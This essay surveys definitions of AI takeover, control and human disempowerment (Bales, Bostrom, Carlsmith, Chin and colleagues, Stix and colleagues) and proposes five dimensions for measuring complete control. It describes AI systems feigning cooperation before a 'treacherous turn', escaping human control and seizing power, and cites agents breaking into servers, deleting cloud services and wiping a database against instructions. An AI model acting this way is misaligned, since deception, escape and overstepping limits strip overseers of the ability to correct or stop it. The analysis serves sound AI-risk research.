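# What counts as complete control in AI takeover scenarios, and how it could be measured

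## What takeover, power and control mean

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain power over human affairs, with or without human consent, so that people no longer decide how society develops. The idea began in fiction. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", manufactured workers rise against their makers. Researchers have taken the possibility seriously since at least the late 2000s. They mostly consider scenarios in which AI systems pursue a goal that people gave them, or trained into them by accident, and gather money and technology because these help with almost any goal. Researchers disagree about how likely this is. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, thinks the worry is absurd, but Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for computing with him, disagree.

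People who write about AI takeover seldom say how much control an AI system, or a small group using one, would need to have to count as a takeover, or what an observer would see once it had happened. The most extreme case is complete control, in which the controller governs every person, institution and resource and settles decisions of every size. Nobody can veto or remove it, it needs no cooperation from those it governs, and it keeps its position permanently. Any real case would probably fall short of this somewhere, and saying by how much requires clear terms.

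### Three situations under one word

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales begins by distinguishing situations that tend to be grouped together under the word "takeover". In an AI takeover proper, AI systems themselves seize power. For example, the programs running a country's ports, drones and trading desks might begin to act together without instructions from any human, and keep running when officials order a shutdown.

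In an AI-enabled coup, a person or small group uses AI to seize power. A president with an automated army would not need soldiers willing to fire on a crowd, and could dissolve the legislature without persuading many people to cooperate. Afterwards, a very small number of humans, rather than the AI, are in charge.

Human influence can also erode without any seizure of power. Bales mentions a world that AI has made so complex that people struggle to understand or shape it. For example, a ministry might let a model draft its budget because the model is cheaper, and other ministries might follow. Ten years later, officials might still sign every page, but none of them could explain the spending. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) called this process gradual disempowerment. Disempowerment means that people lose the ability to run their own lives or influence the course of society, and it can follow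 from any of these situations.

The differences affect what one would measure. An index of how much say ordinary citizens have might give the same score after a coup as after an AI takeover, since most people have lost their say in both. One could tell the two apart only by asking who now makes the decisions. Gradual erosion is also hard to measure because there may be no day when an observer could say that power changed hands.

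### Power over people and power to act

In ordinary speech, people use "power" in two senses without distinguishing them. The American political scientist Robert Dahl described one of them in *The Concept of Power* (1957). His intuitive idea, quoted in Who Rules America's *Studying Power*, is that A has power over B to the extent that A "can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do". This sense, power-over, requires at least two parties. It also depends on what B would have done if left alone, which nobody can observe directly.

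Power-to is the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions. It can be defined for one party alone, and someone can gain it without gaining power over anyone. Bales's example is a researcher who develops a cure for cancer. The proceeds let her do more, and so can her patients once they are healthy. A night guard in a prison is closer to the reverse case. He can order a hundred men back to their cells, but he cannot shorten a sentence, leave his post or raise his own pay. Bales points out that the two kinds of power overlap, since commanding other people's labour is one way of getting things done.

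Having power over people does not necessarily disempower them. Bales uses the philosopher Amy Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good.

One argument that humans will lose power to AI systems mixes two senses of power. Its premises are that AI systems will seek power because power helps with almost any goal, and that whenever one party gains power another loses it. The first premise concerns power-to. The second is true of illegitimate power over others but not of power-to, as the example of the cancer researcher shows. Bales concludes that the argument needs an additional claim about how AI systems would acquire their capacities or what they would do with them. For instance, a new mining technique can leave everybody with more ore, whereas theft leaves the victim with less, and a lawful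 buyer can also leave others with less by taking the last of a scarce supply. Evidence of an AI system's wealth or technical ability is therefore not yet evidence that it controls people, though it may be a reason to look for such evidence.

Power-over is an ability, so it can exist without being used. AI systems that held a country's essential military and economic machinery could have power over its whole population for a year without issuing any orders, and an observer who counted orders would miss that power.

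### Control as setting and getting goals

Neither kind of power determines whether its holder gets what it wants, so control is the more useful idea for that question. In their July 2026 preprint *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues complain that even writers who discuss loss of control at length do not first define control. They define an entity as being in control when it can set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A goal is a state of the world that the entity wants, or a set of states any of which would do.

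The goal must be attainable, which excludes travelling faster than light. The entity must also be able to reach it reliably, which excludes winning the lottery without cheating. The goal must not be a foregone conclusion either, so humanity does not control the sunrise. An entity may be a person, a company, a government or a loose community such as the world's mathematicians. Chin and colleagues would also count an AI system if its behaviour is goal-directed enough, whether or not it is conscious. They use "system" to mean whatever the entity uses to reach its goals.

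They also write the definition as a function. Let g be a goal and s a system. Then f(g, s) is "yes" if g is plausible and s has a high chance of achieving it, and "no" otherwise. An entity is in control of a particular goal g if f(g, s) = yes for at least one system s available to it. It is in control in general if f(g, s) = yes for every pair of goal and system it actually chooses. An entity can be in control and still fail to achieve a goal, because the system only needs a high chance of success.

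The general version looks too easy to pass, because a population that had stopped wanting anything its rulers might refuse would choose only pairs that come out as "yes". Chin and colleagues say that an entity in control can set its goals freely, which partly excludes this case, but the function does not record how wide a range of goals the entity could have chosen from. They also let the meanings of "plausible" and "reliable" depend on the context and on whoever sets the goal.

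### The four requirements, in a food supply

Chin and colleagues list four things that control requires. They illustrate these mostly with thermostats and a delivery company, but a government that runs its country's food supply is an example closer in scale to takeover.

The government must be able to **set goals** and change them. It might aim to keep bread affordable all year, with a smaller goal of buying two million tonnes of wheat by October. If the harvest fails, it has to drop the purchase target and arrange imports to keep bread affordable. A legislature that cannot convene, or that deadlocks on every vote, has lost this ability even though it still exists.

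**A working control loop.** The ministry senses (it collects prices and stock levels), decides, intervenes (it releases grain from the reserve), and then checks prices again. Any step can fail. The figures may be three months out of date, officials with too many options and too little time may put off choosing, or ships may arrive after the shortage has done its damage. The deciding step also needs a good model of the system being controlled, a condition Chin and colleagues take from Conant and Ashby (1970). For example, a ministry that doesn't foresee hoarding may empty the shelves by announcing rationing.

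**Requisite variety** is a term from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who argued in 1956 that a regulator needs enough capacity to counteract the disturbances it faces. In the simplest case, each kind of shock needs its own response, so a ministry with nine responses facing twelve kinds of shock will fail on at least three, however good its officials are. The size and speed of responses also matter. A reserve that covers one bad harvest may not cover two in a row, and a ministry that checks prices once a year will miss a spring shortage. Chin and colleagues distinguish intrinsic variety, what a system can do, from effective variety, what it will do, and they read Ashby's law as concerning effective variety. A full granary that the finance ministry refuses to open adds to intrinsic variety but not to effective variety.

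**Goal alignment.** The ministry works through hauliers, millers and regional governors, who have goals of their own. These need not match the ministry's goal, as long as they don't undermine it where they interact with it. A haulier's plan to sell the cargo therefore matters, but his hobbies don't. If the ministry rewards a proxy for its goal, such as by paying warehouse managers for each sack recorded as delivered, some of them will record the sack and keep it. Two loyal offices can also undo each other's work, as when one closes depots to save money while the other tries to fill them.

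Variety and alignment trade off against each other. For example, drivers who must follow a fixed route are easy to keep aligned, but they can't take a detour when a bridge is out.

From these requirements, Chin and colleagues argue that no entity can ever have absolute control. No goal is certain to be achieved, no loop runs without faults, and no system has a response to every possible disturbance. A controller that works through others also hands them part of its control. "Complete control" can therefore sensibly mean only the top of a scale, where some failures still occur. The point about delegation is most likely to weaken for an AI controller. Bales observes that sufficiently capable AI systems would have little to gain from human labour, and a controller that does not need people's work has less reason to accommodate their goals. However, it might still have to delegate to other AI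 systems.

### Whose control, and at what level

On this account, who is in control depends on whose control is meant and over which goals. The warehouse manager who keeps the grain is in control of his own plan, but the ministry is not in control of that grain. Goals also have levels, so a government can lose a depot and still feed the country. Chin and colleagues use the *Titanic* to show how failure at one level can cause failure at the next. The ship could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments and probably reached New York, but five flooded and it sank. The passengers who survived kept their highest goals but lost most of the lower ones. Nobody can therefore judge how serious a report that "humans lost control" is without knowing which humans and which goals it refers to.

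The account also distinguishes losing control from someone else gaining it. In most of the AI literature, "loss of control" means that people can no longer direct or correct AI systems. That happened on a small scale in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and spent days breaking into another company's servers. The agents did not govern anyone, even though people had lost control of them.

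Chin and colleagues are more concerned with people losing control of the things they care about, which an AI system can cause through disruption alone. They report that in December 2025 an Amazon coding agent called Kiro deleted and rebuilt part of the company's cloud service, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. Customers lost control of whatever depended on that service, but Kiro did not gain that control. Forged evidence disrupts the courts in a similar way, because AI makes it easy to produce while checking it remains difficult. Machine-written ration claims could also overwhelm the offices that process them, so that food stopped reaching people even though no AI system controlled any of it.

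Control does sometimes pass from one party to another. Chin and colleagues give the example of a government that uses AI to strengthen its hold at its citizens' expense. But humans can lose control without anyone else gaining it, so a measure of what humans have lost does not show how much control an AI system has, and a claim of takeover needs evidence that the system has control. Chin and colleagues' definition of losing control is also very broad, as they are aware. They cite a proposal by Stix and colleagues (2025) to grade losses by severity and persistence. Without some grading of this kind, the definition would put a missed train and a fallen government in the same class.

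### The objection that nobody controls a society

Some social theorists would reject any attempt to define or measure complete control. In the tradition of the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, social systems such as politics or the law reproduce themselves by their own rules. Watson and Brezovec, whose 2025 paper Chin and colleagues discuss at length, conclude that outsiders can only disturb such a system, not instruct it, and that the system's own workings determine what the disturbance does. On this view, political systems resemble turbulent ecologies, liable to sudden shifts, and control is a fantasy. Watson and Brezovec instead recommend "attunement", which means observing how a system operates and intervening in ways that its own logic can absorb.

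Chin and colleagues reply that attunement is close to what they mean by control, because observing a system, shaping its conditions and nudging it towards an outcome is a control loop. A delivery company manages its drivers this way, since it cannot steer their vehicles itself. Similarly, a food ministry cannot command a million farmers, but it can guarantee a price for wheat and expect them to grow more. Chin and colleagues see the disagreement as largely one of framing, but they think that giving up the word "control" removes the means of distinguishing someone who can steer a system towards a goal from someone who cannot.

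This seems right as a defence of the vocabulary, but it leaves the factual question open. Their definition requires an entity to achieve its goals *reliably*, and if politics is as prone to sudden shifts as Watson and Brezovec believe, few ambitious goals for a whole society would meet that standard. Human governments would face this difficulty, and so would an AI system or a junta that wanted to run a society, unless it could do without the society's cooperation altogether.

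### Same facts, different verdicts

Even with clear terms, some cases remain disputed. Bales describes a future in which humanity keeps most of Earth's resources and a flourishing civilisation there, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. The AI systems might leave Earth alone out of some slight concern for people, or because people have weapons destructive enough to deter an attack. Bales counts this outcome as disenfranchisement, his word for humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. He grants that others would say humans had not been disempowered, since they could still build good lives and a good society.

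More information would not end that disagreement, because neither side is wrong about the facts. Bales finds it hard to separate what to call the outcome from how bad it is, because the worse one thinks it is, the more reasonable the word "disempowerment" sounds. A yes-or-no verdict of "takeover" combines both judgements. Separate measurements would at least separate the two. Two people who disagree about the word could both accept that humans in this future hold nearly all of one planet and almost nothing beyond it, decide their own affairs, and have no say over what happens in the rest of the galaxy.

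## Where definitions set the threshold of complete control

Writers on AI risk set very different thresholds for a takeover, the highest being complete world domination by one agent. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with chatbots, sets the lowest threshold for the related term "disempowerment". It counts people as "situationally disempowered" if a conversation distorts their picture of reality or leads them to judge or act in ways that are not authentically their own. In its example, someone is deciding whether to support a development project that would clear a forest, and an AI assistant pushes them towards one side without their noticing. The person keeps every ability they had before, and this falls far short of a takeover, but other writers use the same word for humanity's loss of its whole future.

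Some of the definitions between these two describe what an AI system could do, and others describe what has happened to people.

### World domination and the singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the most demanding terms. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other assets that would enable an AI system to achieve complete world domination. An agent can hold this advantage without using it. The lead required depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology good enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be good enough today.

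The United States may have come close to such a position after 1945, when it alone had the atomic bomb, but it did not go on to rule the world. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a plan for international control collapsed when Stalin recognised that the American side could easily outvote his own on the Security Council. Bostrom contends that an AI system would lack many of the restraints on people in this position, such as most people's unwillingness to bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it.

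Bostrom calls the outcome, as opposed to the position, a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must at least be able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government would not meet this definition if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth.

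A singleton need not be oppressive. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine. Even a moral code could qualify, if everyone enforced it on everyone else and it produced coordinated action across the whole world. A singleton may contain a great variety of people pursuing their own ends. A machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions and otherwise leave its inhabitants alone, so that they hardly noticed it in daily life. An observer looking for curfews and checkpoints could live under one for years without detecting it.

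Bostrom's definition of a singleton does not require permanence. He thinks a singleton might be perpetually stable if surveillance and similar technologies let it stop challengers from emerging. A badly run state today can lose ground to its rivals, be invaded, or lose people to better-run neighbours. He points out that a bad singleton would face none of these correctives, because there would be no other states.

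### Destroying the world without ruling it

One objection to Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage is that it is too demanding. Suppose an AI system launches an attack to destroy human civilisation and succeeds, but a week later the power stations fail and the system stops running too. It never dominated anything, so under Bostrom's definition it need not have had a decisive strategic advantage, although hardly anyone would deny that this was a catastrophe. Some writers therefore prefer a lower threshold, a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to put human society at catastrophic risk. They define a catastrophe as serious damage to human well-being worldwide, with ten million deaths or more.

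An EA Forum post argues that domination may be a much higher bar than destruction because it may require safety from every existing and future attack, whereas an attempt at destruction only has to succeed once.

The objection is right about risk. A government deciding how much to spend on preventing an AI disaster would be foolish to wait for a system that could rule the planet. But this is no reason to lower the threshold for *control*. A saboteur who blows up a dam may kill everyone in the valley without governing it. Complete control is also possible without catastrophe, since Bostrom's list of possible singletons includes some that might be good to live under. Neither a death toll nor a decade of peace and prosperity therefore shows whether people are in charge.

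### Disempowerment without a single ruler

Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, treats the two questions separately. Its argument has six premises about the period up to 2070. The first is that it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. The second is that people will have strong incentives to build such systems. The third is that it will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but are still attractive enough to deploy.

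Carlsmith's fourth premise is that some deployed systems will seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, for example by collectively causing more than $1 trillion of damage. The fifth, which sets the threshold for takeover, is that this power-seeking will grow, in aggregate, until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. The sixth is that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Someone could accept the first five and reject the sixth, perhaps because they thought the AI systems would build something better. Carlsmith put the chance that all six are true at about 5% in 2021 and at more than 10% a year later.

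Carlsmith's threshold differs from Bostrom's because it covers disempowerment by AI systems "in aggregate." Many AI systems with different aims could together leave people powerless even if none of them ruled the others. Carlsmith says he is less focused than some writers on scenarios where one actor comes to dominate the world. His threshold is lower than a singleton because it doesn't require one dominant actor, but higher in that the disempowerment has to be permanent.

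Carlsmith's full statement of the premise requires the disempowerment to be permanent. His abstract has only "the full disempowerment of humanity", and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates the premise in a similarly short form. An AI regime that people overthrew after fifty years would satisfy the short wording but not the long one. Neither wording defines how much influence a person could keep and still count as disempowered. Carlsmith concedes that it would be good to make several of his concepts more precise.

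He is also concerned with disempowerment that AI systems impose on people who have lost control of them. He does not assume it is always good for humans to keep power, so a society that knowingly handed some of it over would be a different case.

### Three forms of disempowerment

Bales divides disempowerment into three forms. **Domination** means that someone has illegitimate power over you. **Incapacitation** means that you lose the capacity to build a good day-to-day life, with food, shelter, friends and some purpose. **Disenfranchisement** is, as before, humanity's loss of influence over the course of civilisation. The whims of a single human dictator would still count as human influence, so a coup that installs one does not disenfranchise humanity in this sense.

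One form can occur without another. People on a reserve run by machines might have good lives but no say in anything outside it. The survivors of an engineered plague might be unable to feed their children and still be the only ones making decisions.

Bales then assumes that AI systems will acquire a great deal of power and that their goals will include no respect for human flourishing. He concludes that human disempowerment does not follow directly from these assumptions. As the previous section explained, the short argument that it does follow switches between two senses of "power", the power to act and power over people.

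Bales avoids calling power "zero-sum" because that would require showing that the winner gains the same kind of thing the loser loses, and that the gain and loss add up to zero when measured in a common unit. He therefore tests only the weaker claim that one party's gain always disempowers another. This claim fails for the power to act, and even if it held for every kind of power, the losers might be animals rather than people. The argument therefore needs further premises, and Bales finds two possible ways to supply them.

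AI systems might seek power over people, either to command their labour or to stop them from shutting the systems down or building a competitor. This power is domination if it is illegitimate, but philosophers disagree about when it is. Bales favours a view he finds in Amy Allen's work, that power over people is domination unless its holder uses it in order to benefit them. On this view, an AI employer that pays well but cares only about its own goals would dominate its staff. On a looser view, the employer would not dominate its staff if they did in fact benefit, and AI systems would dominate people only if they used their power in harmful ways, most obviously through force.

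This route works most easily if an AI system would gain more by force than by trade. Bales doubts that it always would. Even the winner of a war loses resources. People would retaliate, using whatever AI systems they still controlled, and if several AI systems were competing, people might ally with some against the rest. Peaceful trade could give an AI system the labour it wanted and also make people less inclined to attack it. Trade can also be a means of wielding power, and Bales notes that critics see both the Bretton Woods institutions and China's Belt and Road Initiative this way. But an argument that trade would lead to disempowerment would need extra steps.

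The route also needs AI capabilities to fall within what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone, where a system is strong enough to overpower people but not so strong that it has little reason to rule them. A very strong system may not benefit from human work or be threatened by human anger. If capabilities grow gradually, AI systems should pass through the zone at some point, but the zone may not exist, because any system able to overpower humanity might already be too capable to need humans.

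AI systems could disempower people through **the power to act**, as a by-product of taking resources that people need or changing the world around them. Bales quotes the sociologist Heinrich Popitz's observation that someone who plants trees or poisons forests decides what later generations can do. A system that wanted farmland for solar panels would not have to give the farmers any orders. This route does not require a Goldilocks zone, since an AI system might take the land even if the farmers were neither useful nor dangerous to it.

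On both routes, how bad things get depends largely on what Bales, following Ngo and colleagues, calls broadly-scoped goals, which extend over long periods and large scales. A trading system with a narrow goal might have to decide within the next minute whether to buy one share. It needs few resources, and its goal doesn't depend on who runs the world. A trading system with the broad goal of making as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, might try to extract as much work as possible from people, treat minor interference as a threat, and direct civilisation's resources towards its goal. Systems with broad goals are the ones that could plausibly incapacitate or disenfranchise people on a large scale.

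Bales closes with the ten claims that matter most to the case. Four concern goals: some AI systems will be driven by goals, some of these goals will be broad, people will not have enough control to make the goals benign, and the goals will give AI systems an incentive to seek power. Three concern success: these systems will be much more capable than people at the relevant tasks, they will outnumber people, and people will voluntarily hand them substantial power. The last three are that the Goldilocks zone exists, that force works better than cooperation, and that AI systems will seek power in situations where gaining it disempowers others.

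Disempowerment does not require all ten to be true, and would not be certain even if they were. Mild disempowerment could follow from a few of them. To leave people with almost nothing, or with no influence over civilisation, AI systems would have to take nearly everything and keep it against resistance. Bales therefore concludes that the most radical forms require extremely strong AI empowerment. He finds the existing arguments for such empowerment speculative and is sceptical, but regards the matter as unsettled.

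### Do the goals have to be unbounded?

The claim about broadly-scoped goals seems the weakest of the ten relative to how much depends on it. The claims about force and the Goldilocks zone affect only the first route, whereas the most severe outcomes on both routes depend on broad goals. Bales says that whether AI systems will develop such goals is an open empirical question.

The usual reason to expect AI systems to seek power, as *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* summarises it, is that power is valuable to agents with many different goals. This gives a system a reason to seek some power, but a reason to seek unlimited power would have to come from the goal itself. An AI system whose job is to deliver two million tonnes of grain by October might benefit from a second fleet of ships, but a hundredth fleet would sit in port, and seizing it would increase the chance that somebody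 switched the system off. More power might still raise the system's chance of success from 99.98% to 99.99%, but a system with a narrow goal in Bales's sense gives no weight to such tiny gains.

Training might produce such a goal by accident, but it seems easier to imagine people supplying one on purpose. A company that wants its profits to grow every year, forever, already has a goal with no limit in time or size, and it could give that goal to the software that runs the company. The owners would presumably want the software to stay within the law, so the danger would also depend on whether anyone could still correct the software.

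But the premise may not be necessary. Bales concedes in his notes that many systems with narrow goals might together strip an area of resources, as locusts do, even if each took very little. A coalition of such systems might even find that seizing control is the easiest way to serve every member's goal, though he thinks this relies on strong assumptions about their power and coordination. He sets these cases aside because modelling the interactions of many AI systems would take a separate paper. That leaves a large gap, because many AI systems already work for many different owners.

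His conclusion therefore seems sound for a seizure of power by one system, which would need both enormous capability and a goal that nothing could satisfy. When many ordinary systems gradually displace people, no single system needs a broad goal or exceptional power, though together they would still have to become very powerful.

### Loss of control and its degrees

Governments mostly discuss loss of control, where the threshold depends on what people can no longer do to AI systems. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Their section covers *active* loss of control, which they think can happen only if AI systems are able to undermine human control, have a propensity to do so, and are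 deployed in a way that gives them the opportunity.

They distinguish this from *passive* loss of control, in which people come to rely so heavily on AI for decisions and other important functions that their own control weakens. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) distinguishes the two by behaviour. In the active case an AI system works against human control, and in the passive case people stop exercising meaningful oversight, for whatever reason. The paper also mentions a more demanding idea, Aguirre's "control inversion", which is the only one of the three that includes the AI system gaining control of people, specifically those who were supposed to control it.

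Small changes in wording move the threshold a long way. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared the 2025 edition of the safety report with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code covers the risk that people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". By that wording, control has arguably been lost many times already, for instance when a coding system wiped a company's database after its user had told it to change nothing. Under the 2025 report's definition, control is lost only if there is no clear path to regaining it, which excludes the database incident. Stix and colleagues noted that this left open whether a very costly recovery counted as a path. Under the 2026 definition, control also counts as lost if regaining it would be extremely costly.

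Stix and colleagues wanted to measure loss of control by degree rather than set a single threshold. Their first axis is severity, which is how many people an event affects and how badly. The second is persistence, which is how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing more harm and to halt whatever it has already set off. Halting the harm doesn't require reversing the damage already done. They searched 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions of loss of control, but only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage.

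They placed the 12 on a scale from 0 to 100 using the formula

score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The top of the scale is $550 trillion, and each tenfold increase in damage adds about 6.8 points. An event that causes less than roughly $1.4 billion in damage, or 62 points, is a *Deviation*. That line is the $1 billion threshold the US government used in 2011 to identify national-level events, adjusted for inflation. Above that line is *Bounded* loss of control, which is very damaging and hard, but still possible, to contain. *Strict* loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction.

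The two axes are a good idea, but the numbers do not yet measure them separately. The scenarios said so little about persistence that Stix and colleagues used the same dollar figure for both axes. Every point therefore falls on one diagonal, and a short disaster lands in the same place as a slow one with the same cost. They acknowledge this and invite better methods. A bigger limitation for the study of takeover is that they left out human disempowerment because of its uncertain nature. A permanent AI government under which the economy kept growing might cause no economic loss at all, and so might not register on a scale of damage.

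### Five dimensions of control

Reading these definitions together suggests five dimensions on which control can be more or less complete.

Carlsmith's "nearly all of humanity" and Bostrom's condition about space colonies both concern **scope**, or how many of the world's people, institutions and resources the controller governs. **Depth** refers to which decisions the controller can settle. A singleton need only control major features such as taxation, whereas incapacitation can extend to what a family eats. **Exclusivity** means that no one else can veto, resist or remove the controller. Bostrom's definition includes it as the power to prevent any threat.

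**Independence** means the controller does not need the cooperation of those it controls. The idea comes from Bales's Goldilocks zone, where AI systems can overpower people but still have a use for their work. **Durability** is how long control lasts and how hard it is to reverse. Carlsmith requires control to be permanent, while Bengio and colleagues require regaining it to be at least extremely costly.

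I combined these five from several sources, none of which sets them all out together, and other divisions are possible. Legitimacy is the most obvious candidate for a sixth, since Bales needs it to define domination, but it concerns whether control is rightful rather than how complete it is. Complete control means scoring the maximum on all five. The table shows how close each definition comes to describing it.

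| Definition | Scope | Depth | Exclusivity | Independence | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive strategic advantage | Whole world | "Domination", unspecified | Enough to overcome all rivals | Left out | Left out |
| Singleton | Everything within reach | Major features only | Required | Left out | Can prevent threats; may be permanent |
| Permanent disempowerment | Nearly all people | "Full", unspecified | Against humans only | Left out | Required in the long wording |
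| Domination | Any number of people | Whatever the power covers | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Incapacitation | Any number of people | Daily life | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Disenfranchisement | Humanity as a whole | The direction of civilisation | Against humans only | Left out | Left out |
| Active loss of control | The AI systems themselves | Left out | Nobody controls the systems | Left out | Recovery extremely costly or impossible |
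| Strict loss of control | All of humanity | Left out | Left out | Left out | Required |

The column for independence is empty. Bales comes closest to filling it, but uses independence as a premise about whether AI systems would bother to rule people, not as part of the definition of ruling them. This seems a serious omission. A dictator who needs miners has to keep enough of them alive and working, and a general strike can bring him down. A controller that could mine its own ore would not have that weakness, even if it governed the same territory under the same laws.

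### One scenario under each definition

In one possible future, AI systems run most of the world's firms, payments and logistics, and most people are richer than their grandparents were. Voters still elect governments, which pass laws, command armies and have the legal authority to switch the systems off. No AI system has yet refused a lawful order. But governments leave the systems on because without them the lorries would stop, the shops would empty within days and famine would follow.

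A **decisive strategic advantage** has to belong to some agent, and the facts given do not establish that any agent has one. If the systems work for thousands of rival firms, none of them could dominate the world alone. If the systems could act as one, they might blackmail governments by threatening to halt deliveries and starve people, but that is closer to destruction than to rule. Soldiers could also seize the warehouses, and the systems might need human technicians to keep the power stations running.

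There is also no visible **singleton**. There are still several governments, and each can raise its own taxes. However, Bostrom allows for a singleton that hides behind ordinary life, so the visible facts cannot rule one out. It would help to know what happened when a government tried to act against the systems' interests.

Carlsmith's **permanent disempowerment** does not fit either. People handed these systems their jobs because it was convenient, and no system in the story seeks power against their wishes. Governments might also reduce their dependence over time, which would make the situation long-lasting but not permanent.

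Bales's definition of **domination** would give a more worrying answer. It counts power over people whether or not anyone uses it, and systems that control the food supply could plausibly make a government change its mind. If nothing obliges the systems to take human interests into account, that power is illegitimate, and people are already dominated in the potential sense, though not yet in the active sense, since nobody has made the threat. **Incapacitation** has not happened, because people are living well. **Disenfranchisement** has partly happened. Parliaments make the laws, but AI systems decide what most factories build and where the money goes, and those choices also shape civilisation.

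**Loss of control** requires that the systems be outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly. Switching everything off would certainly meet the second condition, but the famine does not prove the first. No government could cut off its national electricity grid for a month without killing people, yet engineers direct the grid every day. If ministers can still tell the AI systems to send grain to one port and not another, they have control, even without a usable off switch. If they have stopped checking what the systems do and simply sign the forms, they have lost control passively. Active loss would require the systems to work against them.

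*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) supports that caution about dependence. It treats human agency as a quantity between 0 and 1, where 1 means that people have strong practical influence over important objectives and can challenge and revise the arrangements that govern AI. Disempowerment is permanent only if people lose this influence and never again have a realistic way to restore it, and dependence alone does not establish either condition.

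Such a situation has not yet caused any damage to enter on the scale of Stix and colleagues. They call it a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could acquire, enough resources and permissions to cause a loss of control once something triggers it, which might be a misaligned goal or a malfunction. Suppose a government panicked, shut the systems down and caused a famine that cost $10 trillion. The formula would give 88 points, well inside the range for Bounded loss of control. Judged by cost alone, the shutdown would look far worse than the years of dependence that made it so dangerous, even though it was an exercise of human control.

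Most of these disagreements arise because the definitions treat a few facts differently. Bales counts unused power, whereas Stix and colleagues count damage already done. Bostrom requires the AI systems to act as one agent, but Carlsmith does not. Carlsmith's definition also depends on how people lost their power, while Bales's definition of disenfranchisement does not.

The five dimensions give a mixed result. The systems' scope is very wide in the economy but narrow in the courts and the armies. Their depth extends to the price of bread but not to criminal law. Exclusivity is incomplete because governments can still veto the systems' decisions, though with terrible consequences. Independence is unknown because no one has found out whether the systems could maintain their own power stations and chip factories. Durability depends on how quickly people could build another way of feeding themselves.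 The point of no return would come when they could no longer do so.

Suppose the governments then spend ten years filling granaries and training human dispatchers, so that a shutdown would cause a month of rationing instead of a famine. The AI systems would still run as many firms as before, so their market share would not change. But the governments could now use their veto, and the systems would have much less power over them.

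## How an advantage turns into control in the main takeover models

Owning the world's most capable AI system does not by itself let a company govern anyone, because soldiers still obey their officers and tax offices still answer to a minister. Writers on takeover have three main models of how soldiers and tax offices could come to answer to the company, or to the AI system itself: a single AI system far ahead of all others, an AI-enabled coup, and gradual disempowerment.

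| | Single AI system | AI-enabled coup | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting advantage | Abilities beyond those of the rest of civilisation combined | Command of AI workers or abilities that others lack | AI does each job better or more cheaply than people |
| Step that transfers control | Open attack after secret preparation | Loyal forces become strong enough to stop others intervening | No single step |
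| Cooperation still needed | Its makers', until it escapes | That of the people who build and deploy the systems | Nearly everyone's, for years |
| What outsiders could see | Good behaviour, then an attack | Open loyalties, but perhaps not hidden ones | Every step, though each looks ordinary |
| Who rules at the end | The AI system | One person or a small group | AI systems, a rich few, or nobody in particular |

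### One system far ahead of all others

The best-known account of a lone AI system taking over, in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, has four phases. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, researchers first build a "seed AI" that can help improve its own design (pre-criticality). Once the system is doing most of that work itself, its abilities grow very quickly (recursive self-improvement). It then makes a long-term plan, pretends to be friendly and, if necessary, escapes from human control (covert preparation). Finally, it carries out the plan openly, perhaps killing people at the outset so that nobody can oppose it (overt implementation).

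Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would help such a system: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. A program that could break into more computers than any human team could would not qualify if the world's security staff, with their own software, could together keep it out. The system would not need all six at the start, because one that excelled at AI research could use it to develop the others.

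In this account, the researchers lose control of the system during covert preparation, possibly without knowing, but the system doesn't control anyone until the last phase. In between, it still depends on the people who run its machines and could switch them off. It might also look for human allies, as conquerors often have, but it would no longer need anyone after it had won.

Outsiders would have little evidence of whether a system is safe, because of what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. An unsafe system cooperates while it is weak, more convincingly as it gets smarter, and strikes without warning once it is strong enough. A safe system would produce the same record of good behaviour up to that day, so outsiders could not tell the two apart even from ten years of clean test results.

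Bostrom also asks how capable an agent would have to be to keep expanding once it had no opponents. He calls this level the wise-singleton sustainability threshold, and thinks it is low enough that a patient, well-coordinated agent with only human intelligence could eventually take over much of the reachable universe. If he is right, nearly all the difficulty lies in getting rid of opponents.

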